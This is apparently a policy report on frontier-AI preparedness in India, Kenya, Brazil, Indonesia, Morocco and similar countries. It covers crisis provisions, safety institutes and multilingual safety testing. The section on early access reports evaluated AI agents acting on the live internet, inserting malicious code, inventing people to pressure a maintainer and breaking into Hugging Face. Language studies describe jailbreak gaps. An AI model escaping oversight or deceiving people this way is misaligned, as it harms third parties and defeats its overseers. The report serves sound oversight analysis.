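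| Brazil | Senate's bill: duties for makers of general-purpose models, and reports of incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure | Would tell the authorities about an attack afterwards | No duty until the bill becomes law |
| India | Safety institute to test AI systems for risks; new laws on emerging risks in the long term | Tests might give a warning, if the institute chose the right model | Commitment, for risks in general |
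| Nigeria | Framework that sorts AI risks into categories | Could hold an assessment of the threat | At most a commitment |
| South Africa | Two-sentence proposal for a safety institute, since withdrawn | None | None |

Viet Nam's power to suspend an AI system is the closest thing to a provision on loss of control. If a company in Hai Phong sold an AI agent for managing warehouses, and the agent began deleting other firms' files, the authorities could order the company to switch it off. The power would be of little use against a criminal group in another country running a foreign model.

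Most of these provisions concern AI risks or incidents in general, and none assigns an official to prepare for an attack. They are even less suited to biological misuse. Viet Nam classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a chatbot that could help someone grow pathogens would be sold for other purposes. Any of the five documents may mention loss of control in passing, but that would not make anyone responsible for addressing it.

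### Morocco's claim to lead Africa

Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco, which is outside the ten core countries, has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, in both its policy framework and its public statements. If they are right, its plan would be a natural model for Kenya or Nigeria.

They quote no Moroccan text in support and instead cite their table of ratings for speeches and press releases. In that table, Morocco has the highest safety rating and is the only country rated below "high" for development. But the safety ratings are based on only a few statements per country and are not specific to advanced AI, and Nigeria's plan has the same rating as Morocco's. They also conclude that African plans seem to ignore structural risks altogether, which makes it hard to see how any African country could have gone far on advanced AI.

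The Moroccan documents seem to concern governance in general. The Conseil Economique, Social et Environnemental, an advisory body, adopted an opinion on AI in June 2024. The summary of its *Quels usages et quelles perspectives de développement de l'intelligence artificielle au Maroc ?* (2025) describes its subject as what helps AI spread, how Moroccans use it and how it could develop.

Morocco launched its national AI roadmap on 12 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Morocco launched national artificial intelligence roadmap Morocco AI 2030* (2026). Industries.ma's *Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed press account of the roadmap, lists a digital law and an AI framework for 2025–2026, certification and a trust label from 2027, and alignment with international frameworks by 2029–2030. It also describes data centres, training schemes and a national language model in Darija and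 Amazigh, two of the country's languages. It does not mention severe misuse, loss of control or an emergency plan.

The planned law, Digital X.0, was under review by the government's general secretariat when Njoya (2025) described its scope in *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity*. For AI, it would set principles of ethics and accountability for the use of algorithms, according to CADE Project's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty*. Those principles could help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit, but they would not set out how a port authority should respond when its cranes stop.

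The clearest Moroccan reference to preparing for AI threats comes from Abdeltif Loudyi, the minister in charge of defence administration. He listed anticipating AI risks among the country's priorities when he opened the national cybersecurity week in October 2026, according to La Vie éco's *Morocco CyberSecurity Week* (2026). A month later, Le Matin's *Cybersécurité au Maroc* (2026) reported that the national cyber agency was preparing 15 centres to monitor the systems of public and strategic bodies around the clock, and that the cybersecurity law was being revised.

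These documents do not support the claim that Morocco leads on frontier risk, although it may well be the African government that talks about AI most cautiously. A policy drafter in Kenya looking for model wording would probably learn more from Morocco's cyber agency than from its AI roadmap.

### What a usable provision would contain

A state that hosts no leading developer can rarely delay a model's release, and it may have nobody who can measure a model's ability to hack. It can still decide what its own officials will do. The table breaks a provision for officials' actions into five parts, each with an invented example.

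| Part | What officials write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Which severe harms are plausible, and where the country is weakest | "Eleven of our 14 water utilities run control software that no longer gets security updates." |
| Developer contacts | A named person and a deputy at each leading developer | "The duty officer calls each number every three months to check that it works." |
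| Cyber response plan | Who takes charge, and who may disconnect what | "The grid operator may cut its internet links without asking the ministry." |
| Fallback | What each public service does if it loses its AI model | "The tax helpline moves to a second model within 48 hours and uses staff until then." |
| Trigger | Events that start the plan | "A developer restricts a model because of its hacking ability." |

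Developers can test what a model is able to do, but only a country's own officials can find out about its water utilities. Officials also need to know how quickly public bodies install security updates. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, explains in Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) that attackers can study a published fix and work out the original flaw within days, and in many cases within hours. Anyone who has not installed the fix is then easier to attack than before.

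Suppose a ministry installs all updates on the first day of each month, and attackers need two days to work out a flaw from its fix. If one important fix comes out on a random day each month, the ministry is exposed for about 13 days in 30. If AI helps suppliers find flaws faster and four such fixes come out each month, the ministry is exposed for about 22 days. The ministry becomes less safe without changing anything, because its suppliers' better defensive work gives attackers more fixes to study. A threat assessment from 2024 would not have included this added risk.

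The developer contacts matter most when an attacker uses a company's own service, because the company can close the account. They are less useful with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't switch off the copies.

A fallback model should also be tested before it is needed. If a hospital's triage tool has to switch to another company's model overnight, the old test results no longer apply. An open-weight model stored in the country protects best against a cut in access, although it may give worse answers.

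A government without its own laboratory can use findings from elsewhere to trigger its plan. Folha reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to Anthropic's restricted models, judged that they could overcome weak defences on their own. A finding like that could trigger the plan in Abuja as well as in London. The first step should be small, such as a same-day meeting between the cyber agency and the largest utilities, because officials would soon ignore a plan that was triggered by every alarming headline.

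On the four-level scale, a published plan that assigns each task to a named body would count as a commitment. A report on a rehearsal, including what went wrong, would count as a public record.

### The Mythos restriction and the June export controls

Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists the companies that formed the project with Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. All of these are American. Engineers with access told Folha that such models make the search for flaws up to ten times faster, and a consultant at the security company Palo Alto Networks said that two years of work had been done better in four months.

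There was a good case for the restriction, since a tool that finds software flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. The programme also helped countries outside it, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers in Lagos get the fix once they install the update. But nobody in the programme was likely to examine the software that a state tax office in Nigeria had commissioned from a local firm.

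*Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), by the economist Lalitagauri Kulkarni in Business Standard, recounts how the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to limit access by foreign nationals, and the company suspended access to both models. In less than two weeks, more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions had access again, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to engage more closely with US authorities. The models returned to the market on 1 July.

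This was a mild test of fallback plans because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the controls, so few public services abroad could have come to depend on it. Losing access for 19 days would be far more serious if hospitals had used the model for a year. The order in which customers regained access also matters for planning, because a foreign ministry or hospital should expect to wait longer than an American bank.

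### India's substitute models

India began preparing for Anthropic's Mythos model before it had access to it. In early July, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that India was in talks with the United States about Project Glasswing and was already testing critical systems with other models. By 13 July the national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, had a "war room", a closed environment where staff used substitute models to look for flaws in software code and fix them. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos and acknowledged that US export restrictions were a hurdle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

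Both news reports give the figure of 60–70%, but the earlier one uses it for the share of the testing exercise that existing models could carry out, and the later one for how much of Mythos's capability the substitutes offered. If India had planned 1,000 checks and the substitutes could do 650, officials would know which 350 were left. But a model with 65% of Mythos's capability might run all 1,000 checks and miss the flaws that are hardest to find, and nobody would know where they were. Neither report explains how officials arrived at the figure, so it is best read as a rough guess. The exercise was still worthwhile, since attackers could no longer use the flaws that CERT-In fixed in July.

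On 3 November, unnamed ministry sources said that CERT-In now had access to Mythos. The summary at the top of Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) describes tests with limited data in an isolated environment. In the article itself, the sources said that the agency would start experimenting and would proceed slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Anthropic had not publicly described the arrangement. Four months had passed since Krishnan spoke of talks with the United States. India has a larger market and more diplomatic weight than most of the core countries.

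The restrictions also affected India's spending plans. Officials quoted in Telecomlive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* said a revised version of the government's AI programme would probably have four pillars: sovereignty, safety, talent and research. The sovereignty pillar is meant to keep critical infrastructure and datasets available to Indian users whatever happens in world politics. In a white paper, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser also calls Indian foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) a strategic priority. A domestic model would help if a foreign government cut off access, but it would need to be nearly as good as Mythos to match an attacker who had a model of that quality.

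### India's consultation paper

The government has been slower to decide what rules it wants. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, one that combines technical measures with law, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In remarks quoted in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw named "safety related to AI use" as the most important point and spoke at length about deepfakes. He also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. His remarks did not rule out a chapter on frontier risk, which is a different problem from deepfakes.

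By 23 October, Vaishnaw was saying that the risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported that he had promised consultations on legislation within weeks. This was a change from the February guidelines, whose drafters had decided against a separate AI law for the time being.

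Ministry sources sounded more hesitant in early November, telling the Free Press Journal that a tight rule from the ministry would affect everyone and that regulators of critical sectors should go ahead with stricter rules. The telecom regulator had just done so, with draft guidelines that would require operators to set up AI safety committees and report serious AI incidents. This approach makes some sense for a large cyberattack, because the telecom and power regulators know their networks. It works less well for a model that could help with a biological weapon, which doesn't belong to any sector.

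On 6 December the paper was four weeks late. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had informed the US government first and did not name the algorithms. Indian officials therefore had to consider whether a paper focused on safe use and deepfakes was still the right one.

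A short delay to add frontier risk would be worthwhile. But the models will have changed again by the spring, and a ministry that waits for them to stop changing will never publish. It could publish the questions it has now and add to them later.

### Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia

Brazil tried to get access to Mythos but failed. Two government representatives, who asked not to be named, told Folha in September that they had contacted Anthropic and learned that Brazil's inclusion depended on the company's senior leadership. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, which specialises in technology diplomacy, also raised the matter without progress. Officials from seven Latin American countries, including Brazil and Mexico, reported difficulty getting access. Folha found the same situation with Daybreak, OpenAI's rival programme, and reported that only American and European authorities were in either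 one.

Good relations with the United States were not enough to get access to the restricted models. The United States had said that members of Pax Silica, its 2025 initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, would get priority access to American technology. But Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had joined and still had no access to the models, and neither did Brazil, which had not joined. Even the European Union's cyber agency needed more than two months to meet the security standards for entry, so a smaller agency that started applying after an attack would get in too late.

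President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took the complaint to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He called for rules on AI and said that "techno-oligarchs" were acting without regard for the international scientific panel on AI. Brazil's central bank was surveying how financial institutions use AI and mapping the risks, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC monitora uso de IA por instituições financeiras e mapeia riscos* (2026). That survey could show which banks rely on the same foreign model, information that a fallback plan would need.

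Indonesia responded through its cyber agency, BSSN. In October, BSSN urged stronger defences at home while organisations in several richer countries were taking websites offline to repair a flaw called PHP2Shell, according to Juwita (2026), *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities*. Later that month its head, Nugroho Sulistyo Budi, called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and Japan because of AI agents, according to Setyadi (2026), *Hadapi Ancaman Siber, BSSN Bangun Kolaborasi Asean-Jepang*.

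BSSN issued a security advisory on 8 November. The next day the communications ministry sent three letters, addressed to users of the national data centre and government cloud, officials in charge of government domain names, and public bodies that run electronic systems. The letters asked them to monitor their networks, check for weaknesses and prepare to handle incidents. *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber* (Almira, 2026) quotes the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, as saying that attackers were using AI agents and that the ministry was waiting for instructions from BSSN.

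The letters went out one day after the advisory, which is quick, and BSSN was also running simulations. But a deputy minister should not have to wait for instructions during a wave of attacks, and a response plan could have set out the ministry's tasks beforehand. The threat was still unverified. Indonesia recorded about 1.6 million suspicious events in 24 hours on 9 November, but such counts include harmless automated probing, and the figure does not show how many of the events involved AI.

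The comparison does not extend to the responses of Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, South Africa and Viet Nam.

### Beyond the cyber agencies

In practice, India and Indonesia mostly gave the problem to their cyber agencies, and Brazil approached Anthropic about cyber defence. Starting there was sensible because Mythos was dangerous for what it could do to software, attackers were already using AI, and the agencies had staff on duty at night. India went somewhat further. Its central bank listed AI as a new form of operational risk, as Kulkarni notes, and its ministries began to worry about losing access to foreign models.

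A cyber agency is less well placed to deal with loss of control. Folha cites a count of 117 break-ins by autonomous AI systems, made by an observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All of them began with American technology. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cyber teams usually look for an intruder who wants money or secrets. If an agent has escaped its operator's control, there may be no such person, and the fastest remedy may be to call the developer. When Brazil's officials asked Anthropic about access, they heard that the decision lay with its senior leadership. They would need to know whom to call before an emergency happened.

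A cyber agency would rarely hear of biological misuse, because someone who uses a chatbot to learn how to grow a dangerous pathogen attacks no computer. The first sign might be an odd order at a laboratory supplier or a cluster of severe pneumonia in one district, and staff in customs, hospitals and the public health institute would be the ones to see it. They may already have good outbreak plans, some of them confidential, that would help whatever the cause. But a doctor who suspected that an AI model had played a part would also need to know whom to tell, and an advisory about network monitoring would not include that.

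## Safety institutes and testing bodies: which exist and what they do

If a doctor in the United Kingdom or Japan suspects that an AI model played a part in an outbreak, the national AI safety institute is probably the body that can examine the model. Among the ten core countries, India has announced an institute and Kenya belongs to the international evaluation network. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have published its own test report on a named model.

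### What a testing body needs

A testing body needs a mandate, staff, computing power, access to models and a budget, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, a body with a strong mandate but no testers can only ask the supplier for a report and file it, and good testers may find that nobody reads their results if they have no mandate.

These bodies can produce published tests, guidance for others, or advice that changes a decision. Guidance is the easiest to produce and is weak evidence of ability, since staff can write a checklist without running a model. Advice that stops a bad purchase may be the most valuable, but outsiders often can't see it, so they have to rely mainly on published tests. On the four-level scale, an announced institute with a named host counts as a commitment, and a published test counts as a record.

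### India's hub and spokes

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of India's upper house, asked the government whether its planned AI safety institute would advise or regulate, and whether it had a procedure for selecting members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answered neither question. The junior minister, Jitin Prasada, wrote mostly about skills, chips and training laboratories, and added that officials had consulted industry, academics and civil society about the institute's scope.

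The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute a few weeks later, alongside 18,000 graphics processors and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would have a hub-and-spoke design. A hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, would hand out projects to universities, research bodies and companies.

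In May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, start-ups, larger companies, trusts and government agencies with the necessary expertise and equipment to apply as partners. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the cells together would do the institute's technical work. The hub would divide the work according to each partner's strengths. IndiaAI extended the application deadline by a month, to 9 July.

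Suppose the agriculture ministry wants to check a chatbot that advises farmers in Tamil. The hub could ask a cell in Chennai to write the questions, an agricultural university to mark the answers about pesticides, and a security company to try to break the safeguards. This design suits India because no single laboratory there has all those skills, and it means the government doesn't have to hire everyone itself. But somebody at the hub has to combine the three sets of results and tell the ministry whether to go ahead. The hub also needs a rule on conflicts of interest, because a company that sells chatbots could become a partner and test a competitor's product.

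IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks: to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write frameworks and guidelines, train people, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. Its staff could test a particular chatbot under the first task, but the list neither requires them to do so nor entitles them to demand a model from a developer.

### The projects

The government had begun funding safety research before it announced the institute. The ministry's reply to O'Brien lists eight projects. Five aim to improve models or data, including a method at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur for making a model unlearn material and one in Raipur for reducing bias in health care systems. The other three could help testers directly: a set of tools for assessing fairness, an open-source kit for auditing algorithms with public participation, and Track-LLM, a testing framework for language models.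 The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which drafted India's standard for recording AI failures, is a partner in the fairness tools and Track-LLM.

In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five more projects, chosen from over 400 proposals. They cover deepfake detection, forensic analysis, bias and evaluation. One is Anvil, a penetration-testing tool that imitates an attacker to find weaknesses in language models. The company Globals ITES is building it with the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad.

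These projects could give India good testing tools. Even if Anvil works, someone still has to run it on products such as a chatbot that a state government is about to buy, and publish the results. The institute's known public output is calls, project lists and a mandate. Its partners may have tested products in confidence or published results under their own names, so the lack of a report from the institute doesn't prove that nobody is testing.

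### Established, recommended or still to come

Official accounts differ on whether India's AI safety institute exists. IndiaAI's call of May 2025 describes it as established. The ministry's AI governance guidelines, released in November 2025, about nine months after Vaishnaw's announcement, include the drafting committee's recommendation for an AI safety institute. The Press Information Bureau lists the institute among the "new national institutions" to be created, together with the governance group and the expert committee.

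In March 2026 a parliamentary committee published an answer in which the ministry said the institute "has been launched" and, in the next sentence, that it "will be set up". The second phrase repeats the January 2025 announcement almost word for word. The answer also gives the early figure of 18,000 processors, so officials probably wrote it in spring 2025 and nobody updated it before publication.

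All these descriptions fit an institute that is a programme with a name and a funding line but may not yet have testers of its own. This matters to the health ministry with a chatbot to check, because it needs people who can do the testing.

### Money and staff

The budget appears in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), which also contains the ministry's statement. A crore is ten million. The institute belongs to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for the research projects.

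| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget, ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The government set aside ₹20.46 crore for safety over five years, or about ₹4.1 crore (₹41 million) a year. It set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency, and 223 times as much for computing power. Computing should get more because chips cost more than testers, but the safety budget is still small. If a qualified tester costs ₹4 million a year, including equipment and office space, the annual budget would pay for ten people and leave almost nothing for projects. The institute's own share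 must be smaller, but the committee's table doesn't show it separately.

The UK government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, more than 50 times India's five-year allocation for safety. By 2025 the British institute had over 100 technical staff. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because salaries are far higher in London than in Chennai and India's partners contribute staff already paid by their universities. India's institute could also use the national computing facility. Computing power is probably its smallest shortage, since running a few thousand test questions takes very little.

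The wider programme's allocation for 2026–27 is 50% lower than the year before, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*, a trade news report. The committee also complained that the ministry had not spent money it already had, so the cut may partly reflect slow spending. The news report doesn't give the cut's effect on safety. Officials have since discussed a larger programme in which safety would be one of four pillars. This could quickly increase safety funding, as even 2% of the original programme's total would be ten times the present safety budget.

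### Why commentators still asked for an institute

The Hindustan Times published the opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* on 1 October 2026, twenty months after the minister's announcement. It defines such institutes as bodies that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. A body that mainly commissions tools does not yet fully meet that definition. The article warns that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

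Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and helped prepare the guidelines' forerunner, had made a similar point eleven days earlier. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called the guidelines thoughtful but said the country still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Of all the inputs, the government has published least about staff.

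Two people from industry disagreed about regulation but wanted much the same thing from a testing body. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured called for an independent regulator that could demand tests, order fixes and delay the release of high-risk and frontier systems. He describes himself as a testing specialist, so his firm might gain from mandatory tests. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X thought a general AI law would burden start-ups that build on foreign models, and wanted binding rules only where organisations use AI to decide matters such as credit, hiring and insurance. His immediate priority, however, was the ability to test AI systems independently. Business Standard reported that the government had established the institute, which suggests that the dispute is about what it can do.

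Money alone doesn't explain India's slow start. Germany is richer, but its National Security Council decided to create an institute only in June 2026, and four cities were still competing to host it in September.

### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya has belonged to the international evaluation network since its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and appears to be its only middle-income member. The other nine members, all high-income, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member, although its AI industry is much larger than Kenya's.

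At the launch of a research network in New Delhi in February 2026, Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, observed that Kenya was the only country from the Global South among the international institutes, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He also argued that, in AI, only two countries and a handful of companies really make up the global north. On that view, membership alongside Canada and France gives Kenya a voice among other customers for AI, but the companies are not members.

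Membership in the network doesn't establish that Kenya has a laboratory. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists Kenya among the countries that have set up institutes. But the network's members include governments at very different stages, and Kenya's national strategy gives the country no specific role in technical safety research. Thigo, the envoy who speaks publicly about the membership, could attend meetings even if Kenya had no testers. Neither his remarks nor the strategy makes clear which Kenyan body would receive a model and run the tests.

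Kenya has contributed to the network's joint tests, including an exercise that covered Swahili. For a country without a large budget, this may be the most useful part of membership. Its specialists can learn how British or Singaporean testers design an exercise, and they contribute knowledge of a language that most other members lack. Without them, the network's nine wealthy members would have to guess which questions matter to Kenyans. The arrangement would be more secure if a named Kenyan institution had the job and a budget for it, because the contacts can be lost when a special envoy leaves office.

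### Brazil, Namibia and the countries still planning

Lists of AI safety institutes include both working bodies and planned ones. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, maps 11 jurisdictions, including Brazil and China, by governance structure, objectives and functions. Wählisch also lists 11, but has Australia and South Korea instead of Brazil and China. India and Kenya appear on both lists.

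The Delhi study covered "existing and upcoming" institutes, so Brazil's inclusion doesn't mean that a Brazilian institute is doing any testing. Brazil has strong universities and a data protection authority with legal powers. If its AI bill passes, someone will have to check the assessments that companies write, and the Chamber of Deputies is still debating who. A government that sets up a testing body before this is decided risks creating one that no regulator has to consult.

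The Centre for Communication Governance warns that new institutes in poorer countries may not be able to copy the existing ones. They have less money, and their problems, such as bias and low digital literacy, may differ from the main concerns in London or Washington. The researchers also worry that other governments may follow those that are turning from safety towards innovation. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US institute and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. The centre recommends that new institutes bring in people from several sectors, seek more representation abroad and allocate their resources carefully. This advice is reasonable, but an institute with few staff would also need to know which tests to prioritise.

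Namibia's research commission opened a national AI institute in September, Whitehead reported. The commission may want it mainly for training and research, so it is not necessarily a safety institute. If it does test products, its place within a research body could be an advantage, because such a body doesn't have to promote any company's sales.

Malaysia's National AI Office, which the government opened in December 2024, coordinates policy, which is different from testing, although such an office could decide which laboratory should do the testing. Indonesia's cyber agency, BSSN, has technical staff and issues warnings, but its job is to protect networks. South Africa's safety institute exists only as two sentences in the withdrawn draft. The comparison does not cover testing bodies in Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria or Viet Nam.

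### Universities and civil society groups

Where the state has no testing body, universities and charities may do some of the testing. The network launched in New Delhi in February 2026 appeared in the session title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its five founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation in India; Ravindran's centre in Madras; the Global Center on AI Governance; ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute; and the International Innovation Corps.

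Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have safety institutes of their own in the near future. She argued that local organisations work close to where people use AI and so notice risks that a laboratory would not. The network planned five projects within a year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, which could feed a database of incidents
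- guidance for public purchasing
- better methods of evaluation, with work on effects in the labour market
- tests of whether language models help doctors and other health workers

The purchasing guidance could matter most to a small state, because a ministry can make an otherwise voluntary benchmark binding by writing a required score into a contract. The year runs until February 2027, so it is too soon to fault the network for missing results.

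The work required will limit the language project. Natasha Crampton, who oversees Microsoft's responsible AI policy, said that the hard part was extending careful work with local communities to thousands of languages and keeping it going. India alone has 22 official languages. If a team asked a chatbot 500 questions in each, it would collect 11,000 answers. Two people spending five minutes each on every answer would need about 1,830 hours in total, or roughly a year of one person's working time, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

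At the same event, Ravindran also said that several networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and that he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. They compete partly for the same people. Ravindran has advised the government, co-designed an incident database, helped found the network and written in the press about the lack of testers. Digital Futures Lab is also a partner in one of the five projects that the Indian government chose in 2025. So there are fewer independent teams than organisations, and two bodies that agree may have relied on the same few experts.

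The African Hub on AI Safety, at the University of Cape Town, is another university group of this kind. Such groups can train testers, and they can publish results that embarrass a government, which a ministry's staff may hesitate to do. They have no legal power to make a hospital or supplier hand over a product for testing. They also depend on grants and help from companies, and Microsoft has offered data and infrastructure to the new network. This help is useful, but a group that accepts it should publish its tests of Microsoft's products on the same terms as its other tests.

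### How institutes get models before release

An institute depends on the developer for access to a new model before its public release. The developer gives testers access for a limited time, often with the safeguards turned down, and they check whether the model can do tasks such as breaking into a practice network. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to launch. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

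Wählisch notes that the UK institute also needs companies' consent to access their models, and it cannot make a company submit a model for more tests or delay a launch. But a government can agree terms for voluntary access far sooner than it can pass a law, and engineers may explain more to testers they trust. The company also gets a second opinion from the institute's specialists, which it can mention at the launch.

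The drawback is that the institute depends on the company more than the reverse. Testers who criticise a model too strongly may be denied access to the next one. The company can also cite government testing in its own report without revealing what the testers found or whether they were satisfied with its response. A legal right to access would reduce this dependence, and the European Union's AI Office has some powers of that kind. But few developers would accept the same demand from a country with a small market, since they could sell their model elsewhere.

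India has more to offer than most countries, and it used its AI summit in February 2026 to get commitments from the leading companies. Digital Watch quotes Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission on these New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, under which developers agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on benchmarks in many languages. Both would help an Indian tester, but neither gives the institute access to models before release. India's most notable model access, to Anthropic's Mythos, went to the cyber agency CERT-In. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the launch meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe", which also applies to these commitments.

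Early access also brings risks for the testers. In July 2026, agents that the UK institute was evaluating acted without permission on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Its staff discovered and disclosed the episode, then began changing their methods. In OpenAI's case, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation built from nearly 900 security puzzles. Ravindran and Joshi point out that testers have to remove safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, and that no monitoring remained to catch what followed.

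If a well-funded institute can lose track of an agent, a team of six should be wary of asking for one to test. The team would need an isolated network and someone watching throughout the test. For most middle-income countries, it makes sense to set this up before negotiating for access to unreleased models.

### What a body can test without early access

A body without special access can still test any model or product on public sale. It can ask a released chatbot thousands of questions in local languages, examine the finished system a hospital is considering, and repeat the test after each update. A purchaser can answer most of its questions from these tests. The results come too late to influence the developer's launch, but they can still inform a hospital's purchase, which usually happens months later.

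Testers with an ordinary account can't find out what a model could do without its safeguards. Suppose they send a chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous help with computer attacks, and it refuses 990. They learn that the safeguards failed in 1% of cases, but not whether the model could have given expert help with the other 990, which they would need to know if a criminal found a way around the refusals. Testers with early access and reduced safeguards can measure this directly. An outside team should ask the company for permission before testing, because the company's systems may mistake the team for criminals and close its account before it finishes its 1,000 requests.

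Open-weight models are easier to examine than closed ones because testers can download them, weaken the safeguards and study the results on their own machines. Testers don't need anyone's consent, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it dislikes the report. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so testing them gives a late and incomplete picture of frontier risk. But it shows what anyone in the country with enough computing power can already do, which a police force or cyber agency may need to know before it looks at frontier risk.

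## What local tests find that tests made elsewhere miss

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may carry it out in Yoruba, or misinterpret it and give an irrelevant reply. A model can look safe in one country and fail in another for three main reasons. It may be weaker in the users' language, or lack the local information needed to detect a danger. It may also make the same mistakes everywhere, but do more harm where the power often fails and nobody has time to check its advice. Developers can work on the first two problems through training, but the third depends on the clinic or office that uses the model.

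### Language

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with harmful requests in English and in African languages including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. On average, the models gave harmful help at similar rates, in 15.8% of cases in English and 17.2% in the African languages, but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and irrelevant replies rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. A tester who measured only harmful help would miss this difference. Many of the models were harmless only because they had misunderstood the question, not because they had recognised the danger. They will probably misunderstand ordinary requests in these languages too.

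The safety gap between English and other languages depends on the model. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well in both. A third model, Aya 101, seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood little of the Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 requests in English and to 35 of the 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A model with a true failure rate of 4% could still get through 75 requests without a failure, so this result doesn't prove that the model is safe in English. The difference still points to a real gap, although poor translation or scoring errors may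 account for part of it.

For India, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts written for the study, on subjects such as caste, religion and health, which native speakers translated into 12 South Asian languages. Another model labelled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time.

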